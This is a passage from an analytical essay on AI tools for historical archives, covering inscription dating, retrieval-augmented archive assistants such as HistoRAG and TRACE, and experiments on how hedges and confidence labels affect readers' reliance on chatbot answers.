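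Some scholars argued that Augustus had stopped work on the text by 6 CE, because he mentions neither the Pannonian revolt that began that year nor Varus's defeat in Germany in 9 CE. Ramage replies that Augustus was listing successes. He would have left out both disasters whenever he wrote, so their absence doesn't help to date the text.

Aeneas instead compares the inscription with others. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* describes the two peaks as similarities to texts from those two periods. The comparison is useful because nobody could make it by hand across 176,861 inscriptions. But historians supplied the dates of the other texts. If they dated some of them by titles or phrases they already associated with Augustus's last years, the model's results would reflect those assumptions. Google DeepMind also reports that the model's predictions drew on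 official titles and monuments named in the *Res Gestae*. Historians use the same clues, so their agreement with Aeneas comes partly from relying on the same evidence.

The *Res Gestae* may also have been in the training data with a date attached. The researchers behind Aeneas had dealt with this problem before with Ithaca, a similar model for Greek. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) tested Ithaca on a group of disputed Athenian decrees. The database dated them to before 446/5 BCE, following a convention based on the shape of the letter sigma, but recent scholars had moved many of them to the 420s. The researchers trained Ithaca without these decrees, then used it to date them. The average predicted date was 421 BCE. Ithaca's dates differed from the newer scholarly dates by an average of 5 years, compared with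 27 years for the dates in the database.

That is much better evidence than the two peaks. Ithaca was trained without the decrees, its predictions contradicted the dates in its own database, and it worked from transcribed text without the letter shapes that had caused the dispute. It still relied on historians' dates for every other inscription. Google DeepMind's announcement does not report removing the *Res Gestae* from the training data. A fair test would have to remove every copy, since Romans inscribed the text in several cities.

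The shape of a predicted date distribution also needs careful interpretation. To train Ithaca, Assael and colleagues turned a range such as 300–250 BCE into five decades with a probability of 20% each, so the model learns to reproduce the width of historians' ranges and any disagreement between them. The researchers also measured error from the average of the predicted dates. Suppose a model put half its probability at 5 BCE and half at 15 CE. The average would be about 5 CE, which is close to both scholarly ranges but inside neither, and the model would still score well. If the 13-year figure for Aeneas was calculated the same way, it doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

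A single distribution also implies that only one date can be correct, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. If Kornemann was right that the text was written in stages, each peak could be correct for different passages. Dating each chapter separately would be a more informative test.

The two peaks therefore summarize well which dated texts the *Res Gestae* resembles, but they give little reason to prefer either date. The parallels are more useful for settling the question, because a historian can look up each one and check the evidence for its date.

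### From a scanned page to a cited answer

Aeneas handles one kind of source. Most archive assistants instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents first and a language model answers from them. For John Webb's town it might work like this:

1. The archive scans its volumes, and software transcribes the pages.
2. A program cuts the text into passages and stores the volume, page and date with each.
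3. An embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A user asks why Webb left. The program converts the question in the same way and picks the ten passages closest to it, often combining them with the results of a keyword search.
5. A language model receives the question and the ten passages, and writes an answer that cites them.

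The answer can use only material that passes through every step. If the archive scanned the register but not the court papers, no question will bring up a lawsuit, and a keyword search will miss any name that the software misread. The fourth step always returns the ten closest passages, even when none of them explains why anybody left, which hides the gap in the evidence.

### HistoRAG

In *HistoRAG*, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) redesigned this process for historians and tried it on 102,189 articles published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979. Their example topic was people's hopes and fears about computers.

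Ordinary retrieval skewed the sources towards certain years. Journalists in the 1950s wrote about the "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain), while those in the 1970s wrote "Computer" or "EDV", short for electronic data processing. A search using 1970s vocabulary returned no passages from the 1950s among its 50 closest matches. Combining terms from all three decades helped, but only 4.2% of the results came from 1950 to 1954, years that make up 10.9% of the collection.

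HistoRAG divides the period into windows, such as six five-year windows, and takes the same number of passages from each. A language model then scores every passage from 1 to 10 against criteria the historian wrote, and it must give its reasons before the score. The historian must read the reasons and decide which passages to keep before a model can analyze them.

The model's scoring can pick out useful sources that rank low for similarity. A 1956 article on workers who wanted the "rationalizers" thrown out ranked low because it used different words from the query, but the model gave it a 9 for its account of their fear of automation. Across 120 passages from readers' letters, the correlation between similarity and the model's score was only 0.275. The two measures therefore differ, but nobody compared the scores with historians' own judgements, so we don't know whether the scores are right.

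The scores also depend on the model. Four models ranked 30 letters in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large gave scores within a point of each other on only 27% of the letters. Keeping everything that scores 7 or more would therefore produce different collections with different models. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann suggest keeping a top percentage instead.

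Returning twenty passages from each time window makes a topic look equally prominent throughout, and a window with nothing relevant still returns twenty. Low scores should reveal when this has happened, provided that the historian sees them before they disappear from the results.

The researchers call the final output *Zwischentexte*, or intermediate texts, and treat them as proposals to check. Several suggested that readers' mood turned against automation in 1964, well before the late 1970s, when an established account places the anxiety. The researchers checked a letter cited for this and found the quotation accurate, but its writer was complaining that the magazine's own coverage was creating panic. That makes the letter more interesting but less straightforward as evidence of what readers felt. The texts also misinterpreted "Rationalisierung" as automation or unemployment, despite a correct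 citation. For readers in the 1950s, the word recalled a movement of the Weimar years.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann have not yet tested the system with practising historians, so it isn't clear whether the extra steps improve their work or mainly slow it down.

### TRACE

*TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026), built for French parliamentary debates and newspapers, returns a ranked list of documents without a written answer. A language model first splits a question into smaller ones, each aimed at one part of the collection. For each smaller question, the program gathers candidates by keyword, meaning and date. The model then alternates between searching and reviewing. It accepts each passage with a short reason, rejects it, or holds it. At the end, it reconsiders the held passages in light of those it has accepted. Documents found through several of the smaller questions rank first.

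The researchers tested TRACE on 1,752 questions about 3,386 documents from 1887. The table shows what share of the documents in the answer key appeared in the top ten results.

| Type of question | Keyword search | Search by meaning | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one document | 77% | 88% | 89% |
| General questions across several sources | 60% | 67% | 89% |
| Sources linked by a shared name | 62% | 67% | 75% |
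| Comparison of viewpoints | 18% | 30% | 67% |
| All questions | 64% | 73% | 86% |

TRACE barely improves on a plain search by meaning when one document holds the answer. Its advantage is larger for questions that require several sources, which are closer to what historians ask. It costs about two cents a question. On average, 39% of the documents it accepted were in the answer key, so users can expect to read some irrelevant ones.

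The failures matter to anyone who wants to argue from silence, because a search can miss records that exist. TRACE never retrieved 36.5% of the documents it missed. It retrieved another 36.8% but wrongly classified them as irrelevant, and it either held the rest without accepting them or ranked them too low. Suppose a town's court papers recorded every lawsuit, survived complete and were fully digitised, and a similar tool had a 90% chance of finding any lawsuit against Webb. If a lawsuit was 50% likely before the search, finding none would lower that probability to 9%. If the tool had a 97% chance of finding it, the probability would fall to 3%.

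Each document in the list comes with the question that led to it, the search that found it and the reason for accepting it. Bian and colleagues have not measured whether this record makes experts trust the results more or spend less time checking them. Twenty-four researchers have had access to the prototype since March 2026, but a systematic study of how they use it is still to come.

### A second system called HistoRAG

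*HistoRAG* (Duan and Guo, September 2026) describes an unrelated system with the same name. It helps teachers prepare lessons on local history from 36 scanned volumes and a set of heritage catalogues. The system sends questions that require counting to a database, questions about relations between people or places to a network of linked names, and the rest to a text search. It answered 82.0% of 350 test questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for keyword retrieval. Nearly all the gain came from counting questions, where accuracy rose from 54.7% to 92.5%, and questions that combine volumes, where it rose from 29.4% to 48.5%. On simple factual questions, the system did slightly worse than keyword retrieval.

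The system's instructions come close to what a historian would want. They require the model to cite a source for every factual statement, report conflicting accounts separately, and state when the evidence is insufficient. Duan and Guo scored whether the answers were correct, but not whether the model followed any of these instructions.

### The case against short answers

The European Parliament's archives and Luxembourg's national library already offer assistants to the public. Critics of such assistants accept that they are good at finding documents, but object to using them to answer historical questions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

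1. To get from documents to an account of the past, a historian chooses sources for stated reasons, asks how each came to exist and survive, and compares the result with other research.
2. An assistant goes straight from a few passages to a finished text, and skips or compresses most of this work.
3. The text looks like an expert's answer, and slogans such as "Ask the EP Archives" suggest that the archive itself is replying.

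Users will tend to mistake the text for history. They may also come to think that documents show events as they happened, that the archive is complete, and that each question has one correct account.

The first two premises are sound, though a system like Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's restores some of the missing steps. The conclusion depends on what users believe, and the evidence for that is thin, mainly marketing, website instructions and social media comments, including one from an admirer delighted to get what they saw as unfiltered history. This evidence shows that the mistake happens, but not how often. People also misunderstood archives long before chatbots existed. The critics reply that assistants make the work behind an account harder to see. That seems right, since readers of a book can at least look up its author's other views.

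The critics' advice would be easy for archives to follow. An assistant should separate finding documents from interpreting them, and archives could call its output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. The page should state how much of the archive the assistant can search. According to one report, the European Parliament's assistant could search 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million, or 5%, and used at most ten documents for each response. Users should also be able to download the exchange, so researchers can document how they found their sources. The critics doubt that warnings about errors are enough, because a user who lacks independent knowledge can't tell when a warning applies.

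The best reply is that most people who wonder about an ancestor won't spend a week in a reading room, so without an assistant they would often do no research at all. Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* that material can stay hidden even after an archive has scanned and indexed it, because users don't know the words its writers used. They worked with 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers from 1762 to 2001. Their system scored 87% on a measure of how close to the top of the results the relevant passages appear, compared with 66% for keyword search.

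This is a strong argument for better searching, which the critics also want. It is a weaker argument for short answers, because TRACE makes sources easier to find without writing answers at all. Still, a list of documents in seventeenth-century handwriting is of little use to someone who can't read them. Many users need the assistant to explain what it found, so the form of the explanation matters.

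### John Webb's departure, with the evidence marked

An answer to "Why did John Webb leave the town?" could separate its parts like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attested | The town clerk recorded that John Webb, a cooper, left in 1664 (town register, entry for that year). The entry gives no reason. |
| Inferred | One historian suggests debt, because several other craftsmen left in the same bad years. Another suggests religion, because three families marked as Quakers left in 1664. Neither cites a document about Webb's own reasons. |
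| Searched | The full register, both published histories and the tenth of the court papers that is online, for "Webb", "Webbe" and "cooper". |
| Missing | The rest of the court papers, the minutes of Quaker meetings and any private letters. None of these is online. |
| Conclusion | The sources searched do not show why Webb left. A lawsuit or a letter might. |

An assistant that has searched a tenth of the court papers can't defend the simpler answer that no surviving source gives a reason, though a historian who had been through every collection could. If damp had destroyed half the surname, the first row should give it as "We…" and the second row should give "Webb" as a reading.

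Software should fill in the "Searched" row from its own log, because a language model could invent a search as easily as it invents a letter. The "Missing" row needs an archivist, because a program can't tell from its index what the archive never scanned. The archivist could write one description of what is missing and attach it to every answer.

TRACE shows that a system can find most of the relevant documents in one collection from one year, and the teaching system shows that answers with page references can be fairly accurate. Neither evaluation checked whether each cited page supports the sentence attached to it. Models from 2024 were poor at labelling facts from the Seshat databank as attested or inferred, but they answered from memory and might do better if given the documents.

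The "Missing" row and the conclusion are the least tested parts. Every question in the TRACE benchmark has documents that answer it, and Duan and Guo kept only questions that a model could answer from the evidence. MHER, the test on names from the Mongol world, included unresolved cases but not the evidence on each side. Researchers could fill part of this gap with Bian and colleagues' benchmark by deleting the relevant documents for half the questions, running TRACE again for about $36, and counting how often it still accepted something as evidence.

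## Whether people rely on answers less when they should

An answer that separates the clerk's entry from a historian's guess helps only if readers treat the two differently, for example by doubting or looking up a date given as "probably 1641". Researchers have tested how people respond to expressions of uncertainty, mostly with questions about medicine, trivia and everyday tasks. They often report the results as changes in "trust" or "reliance", but these words cover several outcomes that don't always change together.

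### Five outcomes that can come apart

Suppose a chatbot tells a reader that Webb the cooper arrived in 1641, and the reader has to enter a year in a family tree. Trust is the reader's opinion of the answer or the chatbot, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. Agreement means the reader enters 1641. Accuracy means the year they enter is right. Checking means consulting another source, such as the register, before entering a year. Self-confidence is how sure the reader is of the year they entered.

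Trust alone doesn't determine whether people rely on an answer. A reader who distrusts the chatbot may still enter its answer, 1641, because the archive is closed, and one who trusts it may check anyway because a mistake would embarrass them in front of their family. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones, so less trust or less agreement isn't necessarily an improvement.

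A hedge can make readers agree with a model less often without making them more accurate. A model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Webb arrive before 1645?", and get half of them right. Readers who reject an answer would give the opposite one.

| Hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 50% |
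| On answers chosen at random | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 50% |
| On wrong answers only | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 70% |

Without hedges, readers accept 45 right answers and reject 5 wrong ones, so they judge 50 answers correctly. Random hedges make them reject ten more wrong answers and ten more right ones, which leaves their accuracy unchanged. If the model had been right 80 times out of 100, the same drop in acceptance would have cut readers' accuracy from 74% to 62%. A study that measured only agreement would report the same result for both kinds of hedge.

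### How wording affects belief

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedges in which 404 people answered hard yes-or-no medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers added hedges at random to the search engine's answers, both right and wrong. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", lowered people's confidence in the system and their agreement with it, and made their final answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

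The gain in accuracy is surprising, because a randomly placed hedge gives no information about which answers are wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that people accepted fewer of the wrong answers. The hedges may have made people think harder or look at the linked sources, which would lead them to reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. The 301 participants read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that its answer was right. They overestimated that chance when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence and the model's. They also found that the model's token probabilities separated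 right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, which they call the discrimination gap.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's confidence. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are now old, but readers still have little besides the wording to judge an answer by. The experiment shows that better wording can improve what people believe about an answer, but doesn't show what they would do next.

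The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a response, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Those who spoke English and Japanese relied on hedged responses more often in Japanese. Hedges are so common in Japanese that readers may take them as ordinary phrasing.

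People also relied on emphatic responses more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%). Rathi and colleagues multiplied these figures by GPT-4o's error rate when it sounded certain, which was 15% in Japanese and 11% in English. The resulting risk of relying on a confident error was about 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. These estimates are rough because the reliance figures come from geography trivia, the error rates come from a multiple-choice exam, and nobody observed people relying on those particular errors.

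### Confidence labels and trust

The largest recent experiment is in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026). In it, 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day.

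The answer came with one of five indicators or none. Three showed the chatbot's confidence as a high or low label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The fourth showed icons for sources, and the fifth added wording such as "Plant experts agree" to these icons. People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

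Participants gave answers labeled high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. The same participants also gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right, but they affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

The type of indicator made little difference either. Plain labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, although most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed beforehand said they preferred percentages. People who saw an indicator often gave ratings no different from those of people who saw none.

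The differences between types of indicator disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need a label estimating its chance of being right. Outside an experiment, few people are shown the correct answer right after reading a chatbot's response, so the ratings they gave before learning it are more relevant to how people use chatbots.

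After the reveal, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Part of the difference may reflect a higher starting point, since people shown high confidence had given more favourable ratings beforehand.

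The experiment was large enough to detect small effects, but it measured participants' opinions of a screenshot and did not require them to choose a dose or decide whether to look one up. High and low confidence also appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so even following the indicators perfectly would not have helped a reader identify which answers to reject.

### Highlighted words and scored steps

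Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured all five outcomes in one experiment, presented in June as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or use a search box before deciding.

A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty signal. Another quarter saw a bar showing a single uncertainty score that the model gave for its whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words highlighted in shades of red based on their token probabilities. Bold figures differ from those of the group without a signal by more than chance would easily explain.

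| Outcome | No signal | One score | Scored steps | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answer (out of 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Agreement | 67% | 66% | 67% | **73%** |
| Accuracy of final answer | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Searched the web | 34% | no clear change | **25%** | no clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | **4.09** | **3.96** | 4.16 |

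Highlighting made people agree with the model more, when a warning should do the opposite. They accepted 89% of right answers, up from 83%, and 57% of wrong ones, up from 52%. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so accuracy stayed the same. People may have agreed more because the unmarked words came to look safe. Some participants found the highlighting useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

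The highlighting may also have marked the wrong words. Token probabilities depend on wording, so in a sentence about Webb, the highlighting could mark a harmless verb in red and miss a wrong year.

People shown the diagram of scored steps instead searched the web less and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues report in one comparison that the share of answers for which people opened a link fell from 56% to 32%, but elsewhere they put the second figure between 12% and 20%. In comments afterwards, 12 people in the diagram group explained why they hadn't checked, compared with 5 in the single-score group and 4 in the highlighting group. The researchers suggest that the diagram gave people a way to judge the answer without leaving the page.

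Checking less didn't make their answers noticeably less accurate, but that may be because the questions were so hard that checking achieved little. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the bar, diagram and red highlighting also look different and the scores behind them came from different methods. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method and display, which is fair for comparing realistic products. With 48 people in each group and many outcomes to compare, the six-point rise in agreement also needs repeating before designers rely on it. It is safer to conclude that more detail about uncertainty doesn't automatically make people more careful.

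### The same hedge on different answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (September 2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether it matters which answers are hedged. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one of 24 and places it. The describer can see the target pattern but not the pieces, so "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them. The 210 participants read the recordings from the describer's side and judged whether to accept each move. The model had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

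| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the model sounded (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
| The description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |
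| The original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 83.3 |

In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted those hedged wrong moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% when the same moves had no hedge. Across all wrong moves, acceptance fell from 57% to 36%. People who read these messages did about as well as people who could see the board.

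No real system could place hedges this way, because it would need to know already which moves were wrong. The fourth row uses the same wording but places hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, measured by asking the model to divide 100% among the pieces. These hedges cut acceptance of the wrong moves they marked from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also marked some right moves, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%.

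Of the moves flagged by the model's own uncertainty, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. On these moves, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. "The model's own hedges" were therefore close to random here, and a model whose confidence better tracked which moves were wrong might do much better.

A further test by Poelitz and colleagues suggests why the signal was poor. When they made the instructions vaguer, the models became less certain, as they should. But when they added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose sharply and uncertainty hardly changed. The models often gave their highest probability to a lookalike instead and stayed almost as confident. A model could make the same mistake with the two John Webbs, confidently choosing the schoolmaster even though the cooper fits just as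 well.

The second row may be the most useful for archives. Describing the chosen piece removed about as many accepted errors as adding perfect hedges afterwards did, and it didn't require the model to detect its own errors. Someone who asked for a pink piece can see the mistake when the description is of a blue one. An archive assistant could offer a similar check by quoting the register entry beside its answer.

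Participants were judging other people's recorded games, so they lost nothing by accepting a bad move. If they were playing themselves, they might be more attentive, or they might be too busy with the puzzle to notice a hedge.

### When people stop answering "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, to test whether access to AI makes people less willing to withhold an answer. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong about these details.

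In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | People | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | With money at stake: without AI | With money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
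| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines, and it reduced "I don't know" responses about as much as before. Without money at stake, people with access to AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Those with access answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers they would have given on their own.

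Self-confidence, by contrast, was higher among people with AI. In the one experiment that measured it, their average confidence without money at stake was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 among people without AI. That is about two and a half times as high, although the paper's abstract says it "nearly doubled".

Financial incentives helped a little, making people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately when advice was available. But in experiment 3, which reminded people of the payments before every question, the average results imply a loss of about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with 3 cents without it.

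The fall in "I don't know" answers is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the fall in accuracy, which shows that people gave up correct answers to follow wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know how unreliable it was, and people who have had good answers from chatbots may reasonably expect another one. Newer models often got most of these questions right.

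In the versions without money, a wrong answer was also no worse for people than declining, so they had the same incentive to guess as a model on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Real penalties had only a small effect, which suggests that this incentive wasn't the whole reason.

The experiments didn't vary whether the advice contained a hedge or record whether people looked elsewhere. They therefore don't show whether people would have kept more of their own doubt if the model had said "I think the turtle is green, but I'm not sure", or whether they would also have declined to answer if the model had. In Webb's case, the danger is that a reader who would have left Webb's motive blank writes "debt" because a chatbot suggested it.

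### Hedges in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from conversations that users of ChatGPT and other chatbots had shared, rather than running an experiment, where people know they are being watched. A language model sorted each user's next message into accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Among replies to something that could be checked, about 29% checked or challenged it.

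The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for answers with a hedge as for answers without one. Users also challenged hedged answers slightly more often, with a ratio of 1.04. When they asked for technical help, they checked hedged answers more often than unhedged ones but challenged them less often.

These are associations, so they don't show that the hedges caused the extra checking. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, where people would doubt the answers anyway. The study would also count a user who opened another website without mentioning it as accepting the answer, so it probably misses much of the checking that matters. But it gives no sign that ordinary hedges make users much more sceptical.

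Many answers also apparently mentioned evidence without giving readers a direct way to check it. About 32% contained wording that appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin caution that their software sometimes mistook other wording for an appeal to authority, and that the saved records can omit sources the user saw.

### Why the effects are weak

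Uncertainty signals may do little to reduce overreliance because they appear on reliable answers instead of unreliable ones, because readers misunderstand them, or because checking takes too much effort. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

Poor placement has the clearest support, since Poelitz and colleagues changed it while keeping the wording the same. It also fits the weak results elsewhere. Warren and colleagues' labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right. Villavicencio and colleagues used the scores their methods produced, without correcting any overconfidence. But placement can't explain everything. People still accepted a third of the errors that carried a perfectly placed hedge, and Kim and colleagues' random hedges improved accuracy. (Poelitz and colleagues cite that experiment as finding no such improvement, but its own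 abstract reports one.)

People often misread expressions of confidence. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, some people took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of it that was accurate, and others how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Some changed their interpretation during the interview. People also attach widely different probabilities to words such as "possible".

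Misreading was probably a smaller problem in the puzzle experiment. On wrong moves with a perfectly placed hedge, ratings of how confident the model sounded fell from about 87 to 36, so people noticed the doubt but still accepted many of the moves.

The effort of checking is the hardest explanation to assess. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 AI users, nearly 95% said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. One interviewee admitted skipping the sources when in a rush. On average, though, survey respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that checking takes too long. People may also check less when they feel an issue is settled, which is one possible explanation for the results of the experiment with clarifying questions.

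None of the three explanations covers the skill that checking takes. In the medical experiment, people who saw no signal often opened links but still accepted about half of the wrong answers. A transcription would help a reader who can't decipher the town register more than extra doubt would.

The placement of hedges seems to me the most important of these factors for accuracy. However well people understand hedges, they can't use them to make better decisions if the hedges are no more common on incorrect answers than on correct ones. But the evidence comes from one experiment that used a weak signal from an old model, and it doesn't show how much misreading or effort would matter if hedges were well placed.

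### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose readers use a chatbot to answer questions about arrivals and departures in a town register.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor placement | Put the same hedges on random answers, on answers the model doubts, or only on wrong answers | Better placement makes readers reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones |
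| Misreading | Tell some readers that 60 of 100 earlier answers with this label were right, and let them practise | Their estimates move towards 60%, and their decisions improve |
| Effort | Show the register entry beside the answer for some readers and behind several links for others | Easier access increases checking and accuracy |
| Lack of skill | Give some readers a transcription of the entry | Accuracy rises even if the amount of checking doesn't |

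Testing these changes together would also show whether they depend on one another. For example, explaining a label may help only when the label is well placed. If it is badly placed, readers who understand it could do worse than readers who ignore it.

Experiments should also vary the model's error rate. The model got half the medical questions, 64% of the puzzle moves and almost all the film details wrong. A better chatbot might be wrong once in 20 answers, and a reader who has seen 19 good ones may no longer notice a hedge on the next. At the same rate of false alarms, it would also hedge on far more right answers, because it would give more of them.

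Each experiment should record all five outcomes, report right and wrong answers separately, and include a group of people who work without AI. Without that group, researchers can show that one hedge is better than another but not whether the chatbot helped.

### Signals of disagreement and silent sources

None of the studies reported here properly tests how people respond when a model reports that experts disagree or that the sources don't answer the question, because the studies' questions all had right answers. Even in the puzzle experiment, which involved ambiguous descriptions, the person giving the instructions knew which piece they meant.

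Warren and colleagues came closest with some of their low-confidence wording. The answer about the drug warned that "not all the sources I checked agree", and the one about the block mentioned possible disagreement among mathematicians. The researchers found no sign that this wording affected accuracy ratings differently from a plain low-confidence label. But they had written these warnings to express low confidence, and nobody disputes how to calculate the block's acceleration, so the result can't show how people would respond to a true report of a dispute.

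Such a report also calls for a different response. A reader who sees "1641, about 60% sure" should look up the date. If historians disagree, the reader should compare their arguments. If the clerk recorded no reason, the reader needs another kind of source or has to leave the question open. Agreement is a poor measure here, because there may be no answer the reader should accept.

Researchers could adapt Marcoccia and colleagues' design by asking participants why Webb left the town. Some participants would get no advice. The chatbot would tell the others "debt", "probably debt", or "The register gives no reason, and historians disagree about it." Participants could answer that the sources don't settle the question. They would then report where they would look next, what the clerk recorded and whether the historians agree.

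Webb's motive would remain unknown, but the researchers could mark the replies about the register and the historians as right or wrong. They would also need to include some townspeople whose reasons the clerk did record, so that nobody could do well by always replying that the sources don't give a reason. Finally, they could ask whether the reader thinks that nobody knows why Webb left or only that the chatbot doesn't. A reader who confuses the two may stop looking for a letter that exists, or spend a week looking for one that the chatbot had good reason to think was never written.
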